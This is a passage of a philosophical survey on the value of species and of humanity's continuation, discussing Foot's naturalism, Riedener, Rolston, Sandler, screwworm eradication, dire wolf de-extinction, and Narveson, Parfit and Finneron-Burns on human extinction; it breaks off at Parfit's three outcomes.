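Much of what people characteristically do is unpleasant, such as deferring to authority, fighting for status and favouring their own group. If such habits belong in a natural history of our species, a person who refuses to join in a persecution seems defective as a human being. If we leave them out because they are wrong, we seem to be using a moral standard that does not come from nature. Woodcock pressed this dilemma in 2006. The same year, Joseph Millum argued in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil* that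 Foot's claims about what traits are for require an evolutionary account of function, and that evolution is unlikely to have made human beings as virtuous as possible.

Some harmful traits pose no great problem for the Aristotelian view. Bull elk fight over females every autumn and often injure each other, so they might be better off if they bred some other way. Lott replies that an injury is bad for an elk because it interferes with living as an elk does, and that using its strength in a fight is part of that life. This reply addresses harm to the fighter, but it would be a poor defence of human cruelty.

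For the human case, the philosopher Jessy Jordan accepts half of Woodcock's dilemma. Jordan agrees that Foot uses a standard not drawn from what people typically do, but argues that this would be a fault only if she had been trying to prove a conception of human goodness from morally neutral facts. John Hacker-Wright had made a similar reply in *What Is Natural about Foot's Ethical Naturalism?* (2009), arguing that we interpret the human form of life with values we already have. In *Apprehending Human Form* (2007), Thompson argued that not all knowledge of our own life form comes from observation, since we know something of what human thought and action are by thinking and acting.

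These replies are plausible, and they keep the theory from implying that persecution is justified. But they also limit what the theory can establish from facts about nature. If we learn what is good in human life partly by reflecting on what we value, then we could not learn from biology alone that the continuation of humanity is good.

A further objection is that nobody can specify a life form without the biology that the Aristotelians want to set aside. In *Teleology and the Norms of Nature* (2000), William FitzPatrick argued that natural selection explains why organisms are built as they are, and that it favours the spread of genes regardless of the effect on the animals. One of his examples is the elephant seal, whose bulls fight over harems on crowded beaches, wounding each other and sometimes crushing pups. Jay Odenbaugh developed this objection in 2017, arguing that if the selected-effect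 theory of function is right, Foot's method leads to moral judgements that hardly anyone would accept, and that if function is something else, her followers risk bringing back the mysterious vital forces that biology abandoned long ago.

Foot had anticipated part of this. To call a feature an adaptation, she wrote, is to place it in the history of a species, whereas to give its function is to say what part it plays in the lives of the members at a certain time. In *Have Elephant Seals Refuted Aristotle?* (2012), Lott defended her against FitzPatrick along these lines. William Harvey knew what the heart was for more than two centuries before Darwin, which suggests that we can often discover a function without knowing how it evolved. (Whether biology makes reproduction the ultimate aim of an organism is a separate dispute.)

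In harder cases, several natural histories fit the same animals. Suppose most wolf packs include a few free-riders, and free-riding benefits them as long as it is rare. We could say that the wolf hunts in packs and free-riders are defective, or that wolves live in two ways, one common and one rare. According to the summary in Moral Apologetics' *John Hare's God's Command*, the theologian John Hare thinks this question has no fixed answer once we accept that species evolve. Tim Lewens, in *Species natures* (2020), calls the general problem underdetermination. He accepts that we have to use the idea of life forms to describe organisms, but suggests that we project life forms onto nature instead of finding them there.

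Evolutionary change makes the difficulty worse. The first meerkats to give alarm calls were oddities, and Woodcock finds it strange to call them defective for having a trait that later made meerkats good meerkats. Similarly, an ancestor of the emu with unusually small wings was a poor specimen of a flying bird but, in hindsight, an early flightless one. Foot's answer was that natural-historical judgements describe a species at a particular time, like a still from a film. This is reasonable, but such judgements then set a standard only for the animals living at that time. They provide no standard for judging whether a species should have changed, such as whether *Bison antiquus* did well to become the modern bison.

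### Good members and the survival of the kind

If all these objections fail, the theory still does not imply that any species ought to go on existing. Foot wrote that natural goodness belongs only to "living things themselves and to their parts, characteristics, and operations". A species is none of these. Even if it is a historical individual, as Ghiselin and Hull argued, it does not eat, grow or raise young, and there is no natural history of how species live by which to judge an extinct one defective. A species can also die out when its last members are excellent examples of their kind, as the last tyrannosaurs may have been.

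The theory also provides a standard for kinds we would be glad to lose. A malaria parasite can be a good or defective example of its kind, but this gives nobody a reason to protect the parasite from eradication.

Hursthouse includes the continuance of the species as her second end, but she uses it to judge the parts, behaviour and character of individuals. She does not argue that continuance is good in itself, so this end does not fill the gap. Similarly, we can judge a chess move by whether it helps to win the game without having any view on whether people should go on playing chess.

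Foot's permission to remain childless is easiest to accept when other people are raising children. If everyone declined to have children because nobody cared what happened after their own deaths, an Aristotelian could still fairly call that indifference a defect of character. But if people declined because they knew that any children would live short lives in agony, their choice would be wise and kind, and the species would end without anyone having a defective will. So the theory can condemn some ways of ending humanity, but only because of the motives behind them.

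### Riedener's argument from natural law

Aristotle could explain why horses should continue to exist, since he believed that living is better than not living. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian who built much of his philosophy on Aristotle's, gave a different reason, which was that God made the kinds of creatures and gave them their ends. Foot drew heavily on Aquinas, as Gorevan (2008) describes, but did not rely on God. Stefan Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, includes God in the account and argues on that basis that human extinction would be a moral failure.

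Riedener limits the claim to cases in which people cause their own extinction and no other intelligence takes their place. According to Aquinas, God's plan for us is a law, and we can read part of it from the inclinations he has given us. Like all things, people are inclined to preserve themselves, and like other animals, they are inclined to mate and bring up young. As rational beings, they are also inclined to know the truth about God. Preserving the species is therefore a duty under natural law, but it falls on humanity as a whole, so individuals may remain celibate. Aquinas seems to have allowed this only for the sake of contemplation, but Riedener thinks a modern Christian can recognise many other good lives without children.

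Riedener argues that if humanity destroyed itself, it would fail at this duty collectively and irreversibly. It would also fail in every other part of its purpose, since people have to exist to do anything else well. He also appeals to the sin of pride, which Aquinas thought the gravest. If we died out through a technology we had wrongly believed we could control, we would have overreached and, in effect, made a decision about life and death on a scale that belongs to God alone. Finally, he argues that human beings are the only bodily creatures made in God's image, so creation would lose its most valuable part.

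In Riedener's view, the duty to avoid this differs from a duty to do good. He compares humanity to a driver who speeds through a pedestrian crossing to be on time for a meeting. The driver means no harm, but he fails to take due care, and giving to charity does not make up for it. Likewise, he argues, we cannot offset a risk of extinction by helping the poor, and the risk matters just as much if the deaths might be centuries away. Christians also may not rely on trust in God to prevent the disaster, just as they may not stop checking their brakes.

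The comparison fits a reckless war or an escaped pathogen better than an extinction in which everyone freely decides to have no children and nobody is killed. In that case, people would breach the duty to procreate, which requires them to do something rather than refrain from something. Riedener could bring the case under his prohibition by treating the decision as a way of preventing lives, and he does suggest that actively preventing people from coming into existence is generally a form of pride. But that comes close to condemning all contraception, a conclusion he wants Christians to be able to avoid.

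His argument still provides an end for humanity as a whole and an authority that makes the end binding, both of which Foot's theory lacks. Riedener suggests that people can accept the core of the argument without God, as a form of perfectionism, the view that we ought to fulfil our nature. That seems too quick, because a secular perfectionist can say that each person ought to live a good human life, but needs a further reason to think that humanity has a task of its own. Without a lawgiver, the fact that most people are inclined to have children does not give humanity a task, for the reason Hume identified. Some Christians have also rejected the premise. Riedener notes that Saint Paul seems to have thought it best if everyone were celibate, and that the Cathars, a medieval sect, considered reproduction evil.

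Riedener leaves open how to judge humans turning into a non-human artificial intelligence. His three considerations may well give different answers. The human species would end, which counts against the change. But if the new beings could know the truth about God, the quality that on Aquinas's view makes humans most valuable would survive, perhaps in a more perfect form. Whether the change was prideful would depend on whether remaking ourselves is within our proper powers.

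### A designed being with its own life form

In Foot's theory a made thing usually has only what she called secondary goodness, which depends on its use to living things. A robot arm, for example, is good if it welds well. But suppose engineers built creatures that gathered their own energy, repaired themselves and raised offspring in groups. An observer could write a natural history of them. The first ones' origin in a laboratory would not matter, because Foot and Thompson separate how a creature lives from where it came from. Someone who thinks only cells can be alive would disagree. If the creatures did count as living, they would have their own standard, and it would be a mistake to judge them as defective human beings.

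Woodcock discusses the similar case of intelligent aliens. Aristotelians cannot simply apply human morality to them, and if they appeal instead to rules that bind all rational beings, they become Kantians. Their best reply is that each rational species has its own norms, and that these probably overlap, since any creatures that live by cooperating will need something like honesty. The same would hold for designed beings. The theory would provide no basis for ranking them above or below us, and so none for deciding whether they should replace us.

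Designers could also make intelligent beings whose characteristic way of life suits the designers, such as serving people without complaint. One of these beings that wanted its freedom would then seem defective. An Aristotelian could reply, as Hacker-Wright does about humans, that rational creatures interpret their own form of life and need not accept their designers' description of it.

Too much freedom of interpretation also causes trouble. Woodcock's example is Francis Dolarhyde, the murderer in Thomas Harris's novel *Red Dragon*, who believes that he has stopped being a man and become something greater. If life forms depend on how we interpret ourselves, it is hard to explain why human standards still apply to him. Lott and his co-author Daniel Groll insist that finding out about life forms takes fieldwork, so nobody can invent one just by thinking. That answers the problem Dolarhyde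 raises, but Woodcock thinks that relying on such facts brings back the problem of the mutants.

A designed kind need not reproduce. Self-repairing machines that were alive by any reasonable test might be built to clean a poisoned river over fifty years and then shut down. If this were their characteristic life, a machine that copied itself and kept running would be defective, and if every member lived as it should, the kind would die out.

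## The view that a species has value of its own

An Aristotelian can judge whether a rhododendron is a good example of its kind, but not whether the kind ought to continue. Some environmental philosophers think it ought to. In *Duties to Endangered Species*, Holmes Rolston (1995) argued that people have duties to species themselves, as well as to anyone the loss of a species might hurt.

1. A species is a real thing, a line of descent that carries a form of life through time.
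2. The line maintains itself. An organism resists death, and a species resists extinction by reproducing with variation.
3. The form of life that the line maintains is valuable, whether or not it is useful to people.
4. This value goes beyond that of the members, since each organism only carries the form for a while and passes it on.
5. Extinction destroys the form and everything that might have come from it. Rolston calls this "superkilling".
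6. So people have a duty not to cause extinctions, unless something more important overrides it.

One of his examples is Chapman's rhododendron, a rare shrub of the south-eastern United States. New bushes replace those that die, and the species could not last without this turnover, but nothing replaces the last bush. He says that killing a plant stops a life of a few years, whereas killing the species ends "a story of many millennia".

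The first step, that species are real, is fairly secure. Botanists disagree about whether the Kankakee mallow of Illinois and a similar plant in Virginia are one species or two, but Rolston argues that such disagreements don't make species mere labels. He compares species to mountains, which are real even though their edges are vague.

The second step is weaker. Each rhododendron makes seeds, and a line of rhododendrons results, but the line does nothing to keep itself going beyond what the bushes do. Wattles (2006), in *Teleology Past and Present*, describes Rolston as continuing the traditional belief in natural purposes in an updated way, and this step seems to need some such belief. (Whether natural selection ever works for the good of a species is a separate dispute.)

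The argument depends mostly on its third step. Rolston knows that it is hard to get from the fact that a species exists to the claim that it ought to exist, and he mainly appeals to what evolution has achieved. The Earth began with no species and now has millions, and he describes a rare flower as "an ecological problem resolved". But the malaria parasite has also solved a difficult ecological problem. Rolston accepts that the duty can be overridden for pests and disease organisms, so he can consistently say that wiping out the parasite would be right even though it would destroy something valuable. But anyone who thinks nothing valuable would be lost will want a better explanation of a species' value than what evolution has achieved.

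### Natural and human-caused extinction

Rolston thinks we have no duty to save species from natural extinction. He says human-caused extinction differs from natural extinction as murder differs from death by natural causes. When a species dies out naturally, he says, others usually take its place, but when people destroy a habitat, they prevent the evolution that would have followed. In Hawaii, by his count, 41 of the 68 bird species found nowhere else were extinct or nearly so. He also sees nothing to regret when a species evolves into another, so he would not mourn *Bison antiquus*, whose line continued.

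The comparison with murder does not support his conclusion. We ought not to murder people, but we also ought to save them from drowning and treat their pneumonia. If a species has great value of its own, we have some reason to save it from a volcano too. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in "Philosophical Problems for Environmentalism" (1986), also questioned whether the line between natural and unnatural can make this kind of moral difference, since human beings are a product of nature.

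Rolston's position makes more sense if he most values the process by which new species form, and he says that he does. He adds that species are valuable as products of that process. But then it is less clear why any one species matters a great deal, since the process has continued for billions of years even though, by his figure, 98 per cent of the species it produced have gone extinct.

### Whether a species has interests

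Joel Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, had already argued that we cannot owe anything to a species. He held that only a being with interests can have rights, because only such a being has a "sake" for which we could act. Interests are made out of desires, and desires require at least rudimentary beliefs. A car needs oil, but running out is no tragedy for the car. He thought that trees have no interests either, because they have no beliefs or desires, and he treated whole species in much the same way: "Individual elephants can have interests, but the species elephant cannot."

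Companies and countries also seem to have interests, though they have no minds. Feinberg argued that these are the interests of particular people, who act for the organisation under its rules. A species has no rules or officers. He still thought that we have duties to protect threatened species, and that saving a species may matter more than saving one animal, but that we owe these duties to future human beings.

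The philosopher Lawrence Johnson disputed the link between interests and desires in *A Morally Deep World* (1991). Sailors with scurvy had an interest in getting vitamin C long before anyone had heard of it, though Feinberg could reply that they wanted to be well and that vitamin C was a means to this. But drought is bad for an oak, which wants nothing, and it is hard to dismiss this as a figure of speech. Johnson held that any living thing has an interest in whatever keeps it working as the kind of living thing it is. He then argued that a species is itself a living thing, an ongoing process that maintains itself through its members, and that its interests can differ from theirs. A hard winter that kills the weakest deer is bad for those deer, but it might help the species survive.

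Even if oaks have interests, it is hard to say what the interests of a species would be. Suppose a river divides a population of squirrels, and over a million years the two halves become separate species. No fact about the squirrels determines whether the parent species has doubled or died. An oak's roots and leaves work together to keep the tree alive, so we can tell what helps or harms it. But the members of a species often compete, and deer will eat a valley bare without anything in the species acting to slow their breeding. Ronald Sandler, a philosopher at Northeastern University, concludes in *The Ethics of Species* (2012) that species have no good of their own, and therefore no moral standing. That seems right, but it leaves open whether they have final value, as the Sphinx may.

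### The last man

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley offered an example that does not depend on interests. The last man alive after the collapse of civilisation kills every animal and plant he can, and we can suppose he does so painlessly. Routley thought this would be wrong. Roger Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, examines what follows if Routley was right.

Routley was arguing against a principle he believed lay at the heart of Western ethics, that people may do as they wish as long as they do not harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man harms no other human being, so the principle permits what he does. If he acts wrongly, the principle is false. But Lamb points out that the example does not establish what makes the act wrong, and that Routley's first presentation of it did not rely on living things having intrinsic value. The wrong cannot be the loss of something useful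 to people, since we can imagine that the destruction takes effect only after the man's death. Routley tentatively suggested forbidding acts that would harm other people if they were there, though he was not satisfied with this. The suggestion is odd because it explains a wrong by its effect on people who will never exist.

Someone might answer Routley by defining morality as a matter of how we treat human beings, so that the last man could not do anything wrong. In *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, Richard and Val Routley replied that such a definition does not follow from what people ordinarily mean by moral words, and is instead a substantive claim that we can reject.

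The example is flawed as evidence that species have value, because the man kills animals, and even a painless death deprives an animal of the rest of its life. In a cleaner test, only plants would be left, and the last man could burn either a thousand pines of a common species or the last thousand of a rare one, with both stands equally old and beautiful. If burning the rare pines would be worse, the number of trees cannot explain why. Many people would probably say that it would be worse, but with less conviction than they have about the original case.

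A different explanation is that the man's conduct shows a bad character, whatever the value of what he destroys. Rolston replied that destroying a thing would not be a vice unless the thing had value. This reply is too hasty, because a man who spends his evenings torturing characters in a video game may be showing something ugly about himself, even though the characters have no value that he could damage.

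Lamb notes that G. E. Moore had used a similar example seventy years before Routley. Moore asked readers to compare a supremely beautiful world with a heap of filth, and to suppose that nobody could ever see either. In 1903 he thought it better that the beautiful world should exist. By 1912 he had decided that nothing can be good in itself unless it contains some feeling and consciousness. Since Moore changed his mind about such a case, our own first reactions to it may not be very reliable.

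### Beauty and particular animals

Lilly-Marlene Russow proposed in "Why Do Species Matter?" (1981) that people who say they value a species really value its members. She argued that we admire the grace of individual tigers, not of the species *Panthera tigris*, and that rare animals seem especially valuable because we have so few chances to see them. On this view, we have reason to make sure there are tigers to admire in future, but the species has no value of its own.

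In *Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (2023), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, Jay Odenbaugh and Levi Tenen reply that endangered animals cannot seem special just because we rarely see them. Wolverines are elusive but not endangered. Even if we were as unlikely to see a wolverine as a member of some endangered species, the endangered animal would still seem special. They also argue that a group can be beautiful in ways that its members are not, as a flock of starlings is when it wheels in the sky. We cannot see all the members of a species at once, but we call the moon beautiful without seeing its whole surface at once. They suggest that we appreciate a species by watching an animal court, feed or raise its young and seeing it as part of a larger whole.

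These are good replies to Russow. They show that people can admire a species, and that its last members might move us as the last notes of a piece of music do. They give weaker support for valuing species that nobody finds beautiful. The tidal shore beggar's-tick, one of Rolston's examples, is an increasingly endangered plant that looks much like its common relatives, which people regard as weeds with irritating seeds.

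### What is wrong with losing one species

In a 1986 paper, Sober asked what would be wrong with losing a species like that. Environmentalists often say that any species might turn out to be useful. Sober replied that if we know nothing about what an extinction would lead to, it might as easily do good as harm. Another common argument is that species are like the rivets in an aeroplane. The plane can lose a few, but it will eventually crash if people keep removing them. This is a good reason to stop before too many species are gone. But it does not show that losing any particular species is bad, and some are so rare that their ecosystems can hardly depend on them much.

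The claim that diversity is valuable has the same weakness. If diversity is what matters, a forest with 10,000 species is only slightly more valuable than one with 9,999. Sober thought that environmentalists would do better to compare the value of nature with that of works of art, which we can value for their own sake without supposing that they have needs.

In *Why Should We Care about Rare Species?*, Alastair Gunn (1980) argued that animal rights cannot explain what is wrong with exterminating a species, and that human concern protects only the species that enough people care about. He concluded that only an ethic on which each species has intrinsic value could solve the problem, but the need for such an ethic is not evidence that it is true.

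Sandler's view is closer to Sober's. He accepts that species can have final value, but thinks they have it because people value them for their own sake. This value is real, like that of a family photograph. The photograph has no welfare, and a stranger might throw it away, but its owner would not accept an identical print in exchange. On this view, losing the tiger, or any other species that people cherish for what it is, would be very bad.

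The beggar's-tick seems to have little or none of this value. Sandler could reply that many people care about wild species in general, including ones they have never heard of, much as someone might want a library to keep even its dullest books. The last man case is harder for him, because if nobody is left who cares about pines, it is unclear whether they still have the value that our caring gave them. Sandler can say that we care now about what happens after we are gone, and that the last man disregards this. Rolston would find that answer inadequate because it makes the wrongness of the last man's act depend on us. But it explains most of what people say about endangered species, and it doesn't depend on the claim that a species defends itself or has needs.

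### An extinction that hurts no animal

Someone whose only concern is animal suffering may not see any loss in extinction itself. Suppose wardens on a remote island put a contraceptive in the food of a mouse species that no other animal depends on. The last mice live comfortably and die of old age. No mouse has suffered, and the species cannot suffer because it has no experiences. If most young mice would otherwise have starved or been eaten within weeks, someone with this view might even welcome the result. The extinction of a plant that no animal uses would matter even less to them.

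Real extinctions are seldom like this, since they usually involve hunger, habitat loss and harm to other animals. But efforts to prevent extinction cause suffering too. Conservationists poison rats on islands to save rare seabirds, and the usual poisons kill by internal bleeding over several days. The advocacy group Animal Ethics accepts that people may want to preserve nature for its beauty or for science, but objects when this harms animals. It considers the common practice of putting such human interests first to be speciesist, meaning that the practice discriminates against animals without good reason.

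This position follows if only suffering and enjoyment matter. Rolston and Sandler both reject that premise, Rolston because he thinks a form of life has value in itself and Sandler because people can care about more than experiences. Neither has to say that preserving a species justifies any amount of suffering, however great.

### Eradicating the screwworm

Biologists may soon have to decide whether to end a species on purpose. The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae burrow into the flesh and eat it, and the infections that follow can kill a healthy steer within weeks. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) discusses whether people should wipe it out. Its authors include ethicists, biologists and social scientists, Sandler among them, who met at a workshop in May 2024.

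Governments have already removed the fly from North America and, until a recent resurgence, from Central America. They bred huge numbers of flies, sterilised them with radiation and dropped them from aeroplanes, so that wild females mated with sterile males and had no young. Doing this across South America would probably be too expensive, so researchers have made a strain whose female larvae survive only if they receive the antibiotic tetracycline. A factory can raise both sexes to breed from, then withhold the drug and release only males, which need less radiation and so compete better for mates. If it released the males without sterilising them, their daughters in the wild would die. A gene drive, which passes a gene to nearly all offspring instead of about half, could spread the trait further, though none is ready for use yet. As of the article's publication, nobody had sought approval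 to use the modified strain in the eradication effort.

Kaebnick and colleagues conclude that deliberate extinction might be acceptable, but only extremely rarely. Most of them found the case for eliminating the screwworm compelling. Its ecological role seems to be small, though biologists have not studied it well, and its removal from North and Central America had no known large effects on the environment. Four of the group explain in The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* that the suffering of farm animals moved the group most, and that economic benefit alone would not have been enough.

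They did not endorse the extinction of *Anopheles gambiae*, a group of mosquitoes that spread malaria, even though the disease kills more than half a million people a year. They reasoned that people can attack the malaria parasite itself with bed nets, vaccines and perhaps mosquitoes altered so that they cannot carry it. They would accept the parasite's extinction more easily. They also opposed using gene drives against rats and mice on islands if the drive had more than a negligible risk of escaping and destroying the species everywhere.

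The mosquito case is the more revealing of the two because fear of ecological damage can't fully explain the reluctance of Kaebnick and colleagues. They say another species would probably take over the ecological role of any one of these mosquitoes. They seem to think, as Rolston would, that even a dangerous and unloved species has some value that we should not destroy unnecessarily. A critic concerned only with welfare would see a reason to spare the mosquito only if the alternatives would save as many children as quickly.

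The screwworm case is harder to interpret, because Rolston's view also allows us to eradicate pests. He would still count the fly's extinction as a loss. On Sandler's view, almost nothing may be lost, because the cultures that live with the screwworm regard it as one of the worst pests. Kaebnick and colleagues acknowledge that the willingness to eradicate it may reflect a dislike of parasites, or an old idea that some creatures rank higher than others. Many Western conservationists officially reject such rankings, though they have killed lice that live only on endangered condors. Some African traditions of thought openly accept a hierarchy of beings.

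Even a successful campaign might leave some screwworms alive in laboratories and so continue the line of descent, since the article defines full extinction as eradication everywhere outside holding facilities. Rolston would not count this as saving the species, because he thinks that zoos only "lock up a collection of individuals", cut off from the habitat that shaped them. That seems too strict. Père David's deer died out in the wild in China but survived in an English park, and the herds now living in China descend from those captives. If the park had let them die, the species would have been lost, and not just a collection of individual deer.

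### The dire wolf

The dire wolf was a large North American predator that died out about 10,000 years ago. In April 2025 the Dallas company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought the species back. Its scientists had read dire wolf DNA from a tooth about 13,000 years old and a skull about 72,000 years old. They made 20 edits to 14 genes in grey wolf cells, replaced the nuclei of dog eggs with nuclei from edited cells, and implanted the resulting embryos in dogs. Three pale, heavily built pups survived.

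If a species is a historical individual, as Ghiselin and Hull argued, the pups are grey wolves because their ancestors are grey wolves, and no number of edits would change that. By the same reasoning, striped cats from a distant planet would not be tigers. If a species is a set of traits, the pups might have been dire wolves, but 20 edits reproduce only a small part of the difference between grey wolves and dire wolves, whose lineages separated millions of years ago. Colossal's chief scientist, Beth Shapiro, at first defended the name because the pups looked like dire wolves, but later described them as grey wolves with 20 edits. The International Union for Conservation of Nature's specialists on wild dogs said the animals were neither dire wolves nor adequate substitutes for them.

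The earlier case of the bucardo, a wild goat of the Pyrenees, is less clear. The last one died in 2000, and three years later scientists produced a clone from her frozen cells. The kid died within minutes of birth because its lungs had not formed properly. There is a strong case that it was a real bucardo, since it grew from the nucleus of a bucardo's cell, with no break in the copying of her genes. So a line of descent can apparently survive a period in which no animal is alive. A dire wolf built from a complete and accurate genome sequence would fall somewhere between the bucardo and Colossal's pups, because its DNA would be a copy of a dire wolf's, but one made through a computer.

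The value of such an animal depends on why we valued the original. A good copy might give us most of what we lost if we admired dire wolves for their size and strength, but much less if we valued them as the product of a particular history. Robert Elliot made a similar point about landscapes in "Faking Nature" (1982), comparing a restored wilderness to a forged painting. Rolston also finds much of a species' value in its history and its fit with the place where it evolved. A pack in a fenced reserve, without the giant bison and ground sloths that dire wolves lived among, would have little of that history or fit.

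In 2014, Sandler reached a similar conclusion about reviving long-extinct species. He thought it could be ethically acceptable, mainly as a scientific achievement, but that nobody has a duty to do it and it should not be promoted as a major way of conserving species. The four writers for The Hastings Center say the result is at best a functional proxy, meaning an animal that does what the lost one did. An edited mammoth, for example, would be an Asian elephant able to live on the tundra. They see more promise in using the same techniques on species that still exist, as when scientists cloned a black-footed ferret to add genetic diversity to a small population.

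The question has already entered politics. The Hastings Center reports that the US Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, welcomed the news by telling his staff, "Pick your favorite species and call up Colossal." The same month, the administration proposed that destroying an endangered species' habitat should no longer count as harming it under the Endangered Species Act, although even a perfect copy of an extinct animal would need a habitat.

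## The view that extinction matters only through the welfare of individuals

When the mice on the remote island died out, no mouse suffered, and someone who cared only about suffering and enjoyment saw no loss. Many moral philosophers approach human extinction in a similar way. They hold that it is good or bad only because of how it affects the welfare of individuals, meaning how well a life goes for the creature living it. But they disagree about which individuals to count. Extinction affects the people alive when it happens, and it also prevents an enormous number of other people from ever living.

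Torres sorts views about human extinction into three groups, which differ over whether Being Extinct, the state after the last death, matters in addition to Going Extinct, the process of dying out. If a catastrophe killed more and more people over a week until nobody was left, nearly everyone would agree that it got worse with each death. On equivalence views, the badness stops growing when the last person dies, because extinction is exactly as bad as the suffering and early deaths that bring it about. On further-loss views, the last death makes things suddenly much worse, because everything that would have come later is also lost. On pro-extinctionist views, the dying is terrible, but the world is better once nobody is left.

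The journalist Jonathan Schell described two catastrophes in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). In one, a nuclear war kills billions, but a few million people survive and may eventually repopulate the planet. In the other, a substance sterilises everyone but does no other physical harm. Nobody dies early, but the species ends. An equivalence theorist would think the war far worse, but could still object to the sterilisation because it deprives people of children they wanted and leaves the last generation to grow old with nobody to look after them. A further-loss theorist would usually think the sterilisation worse. A pro-extinctionist would object to sterilising people against their will, but would prefer the world without people that followed.

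### People who will never exist

Utilitarians hold that we ought to produce as much happiness as we can. Critics have objected that this would oblige people to keep having children as long as the children were likely to be happy. Narveson (1967), in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, replied that the objection rests on a confusion. He read the classical utilitarians, Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, as holding that everyone should be as happy as possible. On this reading, anyone who exists should be as happy as possible, but it does not follow that there should be more people. Decades later, Narveson said his main point had been that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy, but not to creating more people who would be happy.

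Narveson imagined a country called Fervia, whose king announces that the general happiness of the Fervians is about to rise. The king means that a city of very happy Martians is going to join the country, which will raise the average. If ten people each have a happiness of 1 and a newcomer arrives with a happiness of 2, the average rises from 1 to about 1.09. But none of the original ten is any happier, and they could fairly complain that the king had misled them. Narveson thought that a happy baby raises the general happiness only in this sense. The baby is not happier than before, because it did not exist before. So in his view, the fact that a child would be happy gives nobody a moral reason to create it, though its effects on other people might. He allowed that having children could even become a duty if the existing population would otherwise suffer.

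This argument seems to prove too much. If being born cannot make a child happier, it cannot make a child more miserable either, so there would be no reason to avoid having a child who will be in pain all its life. Narveson answered that a couple who decide against having a happy child break no duty, because there is nobody they have failed to make happy. If they have a child they knew would suffer, they do break a duty, because somebody is suffering and they could have prevented it. He compared this to the duty to keep promises, which we can break only if we have made one, and which does not oblige us to make as many as possible.

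Narveson concluded that a universe with people in it would not be morally better than a universe with none. The philosopher J. J. C. Smart had written that he could not help preferring a universe of two million happy beings to a universe of one million equally happy ones, although he did not know how to argue with someone who felt otherwise. Narveson thought there was nothing to argue about, because he considered the size of a population a matter of taste. That is easier to accept when the choice is between one million and two million than when it is between one million and none. Many people who don't share Smart's preference would probably still think that a universe with some happy life is better than a universe with no life.

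A more serious difficulty is that our choices affect who comes into existence. Parfit (1984) called this the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose a government uses up the country's natural resources, so that life there is much poorer in three hundred years. A different policy would have changed where people worked, whom they met and when they conceived their children, so that after three centuries entirely different people would have been alive. The people in the poorer country have lives worth living and would never have existed under the other policy, so the government has made none of them worse off, yet using up the resources still seems wrong.

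Parfit concluded that we need a principle about the quality and number of lives that does not depend on who gains or loses. If he was right, Narveson cannot assume that an outcome is worse only when it is worse for someone. Even then, we are not committed to creating people, because we might think that any future people should be well off without thinking that there should be future people.

### What people could reasonably reject

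Finneron-Burns observes that many philosophers assume human extinction would be bad and move straight on to how to prevent it. In an earlier paper, *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017), she asked what would be wrong with causing or allowing it. She used T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A person can reject a principle only because of what it would mean for individuals, and cannot add up small benefits to many people to outweigh a great burden on one.

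Finneron-Burns considered four reasons why human extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or early death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argued that a contractualist can accept only the last two. People who are never born have no point of view from which to object. The loss of civilisation is not in itself a burden on anyone, though a living composer who wants people to keep playing her music could object to the grief that this loss would cause her. In her view, if extinction involved no unwanted harm to anyone alive, nobody could reasonably reject a principle permitting it, and it would not be wrong.

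In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction* (2019), Beard and Kaczmarek replied that nothing in contractualism rules out a claim to be brought into existence, and that Finneron-Burns reaches her conclusion only by assuming that merely possible people cannot lose out by never existing. They drew on Parfit, who thought that coming into existence can be good for someone even though it isn't better for them than never existing. If it can be good for them, perhaps they can have a claim to it.

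A claim to be created would be strange, because if we did not create the person, there would be nobody whose claim we had ignored. This does not refute Beard and Kaczmarek, but it makes this claim quite unlike a hungry person's claim to food, where somebody stays hungry if we do nothing. Finneron-Burns's conclusion is also limited by its use of Scanlon's theory, which is about what people owe to one another. Someone could accept that a peaceful extinction would wrong nobody and still think that it would be very sad.

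### How bad the end could be

Equivalence theorists can still take extinction seriously. Torres, who holds a qualified equivalence view, thinks a catastrophe that killed everyone would be so horrific that we have very strong reasons to prevent it. People find it hard to respond to suffering on such a scale. One more death feels much worse when it raises the number of murders from three to four than when it raises a war's death toll from 1,984,723 to 1,984,724.

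Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, also distinguishes catastrophes that cause extinction from all others. One reason is that people in a disaster often console each other with the thought that it is not the end of the world. If they knew that it was, they would lose that comfort, and many of their plans would lose their purpose. Mary Shelley explored this in the novel *The Last Man* (1826), in which a plague leaves a single survivor. This extra misery is part of Going Extinct, so an equivalence theorist can count all of it.

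Equivalence theorists find it harder to judge an extinction in which everyone dies instantly, painlessly and without warning. The philosopher Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because when it comes we no longer exist. An equivalence theorist who agreed with him would see nothing bad in such an extinction. Most people reject his view, because death seems to harm a healthy woman of thirty by depriving her of the decades she would otherwise have had. On this more common view, instant extinction would harm each of the more than eight billion people alive. An equivalence theorist would count those harms but add nothing for the people who would have been born afterwards.

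### The lost future

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view, because the people who would otherwise have been born would never enjoy any happiness. He did not think this made it wrong for any particular person to be celibate, since there was no danger that too few others would have children. He noted that his verdict relied on the common belief that human happiness is superior to the happiness of other animals. His argument would therefore have favoured another species if its members had been capable of greater happiness than people.

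Parfit gave the best-known statement of a further-loss view at the end of *Reasons and Persons*. He asked readers to compare three outcomes:

1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

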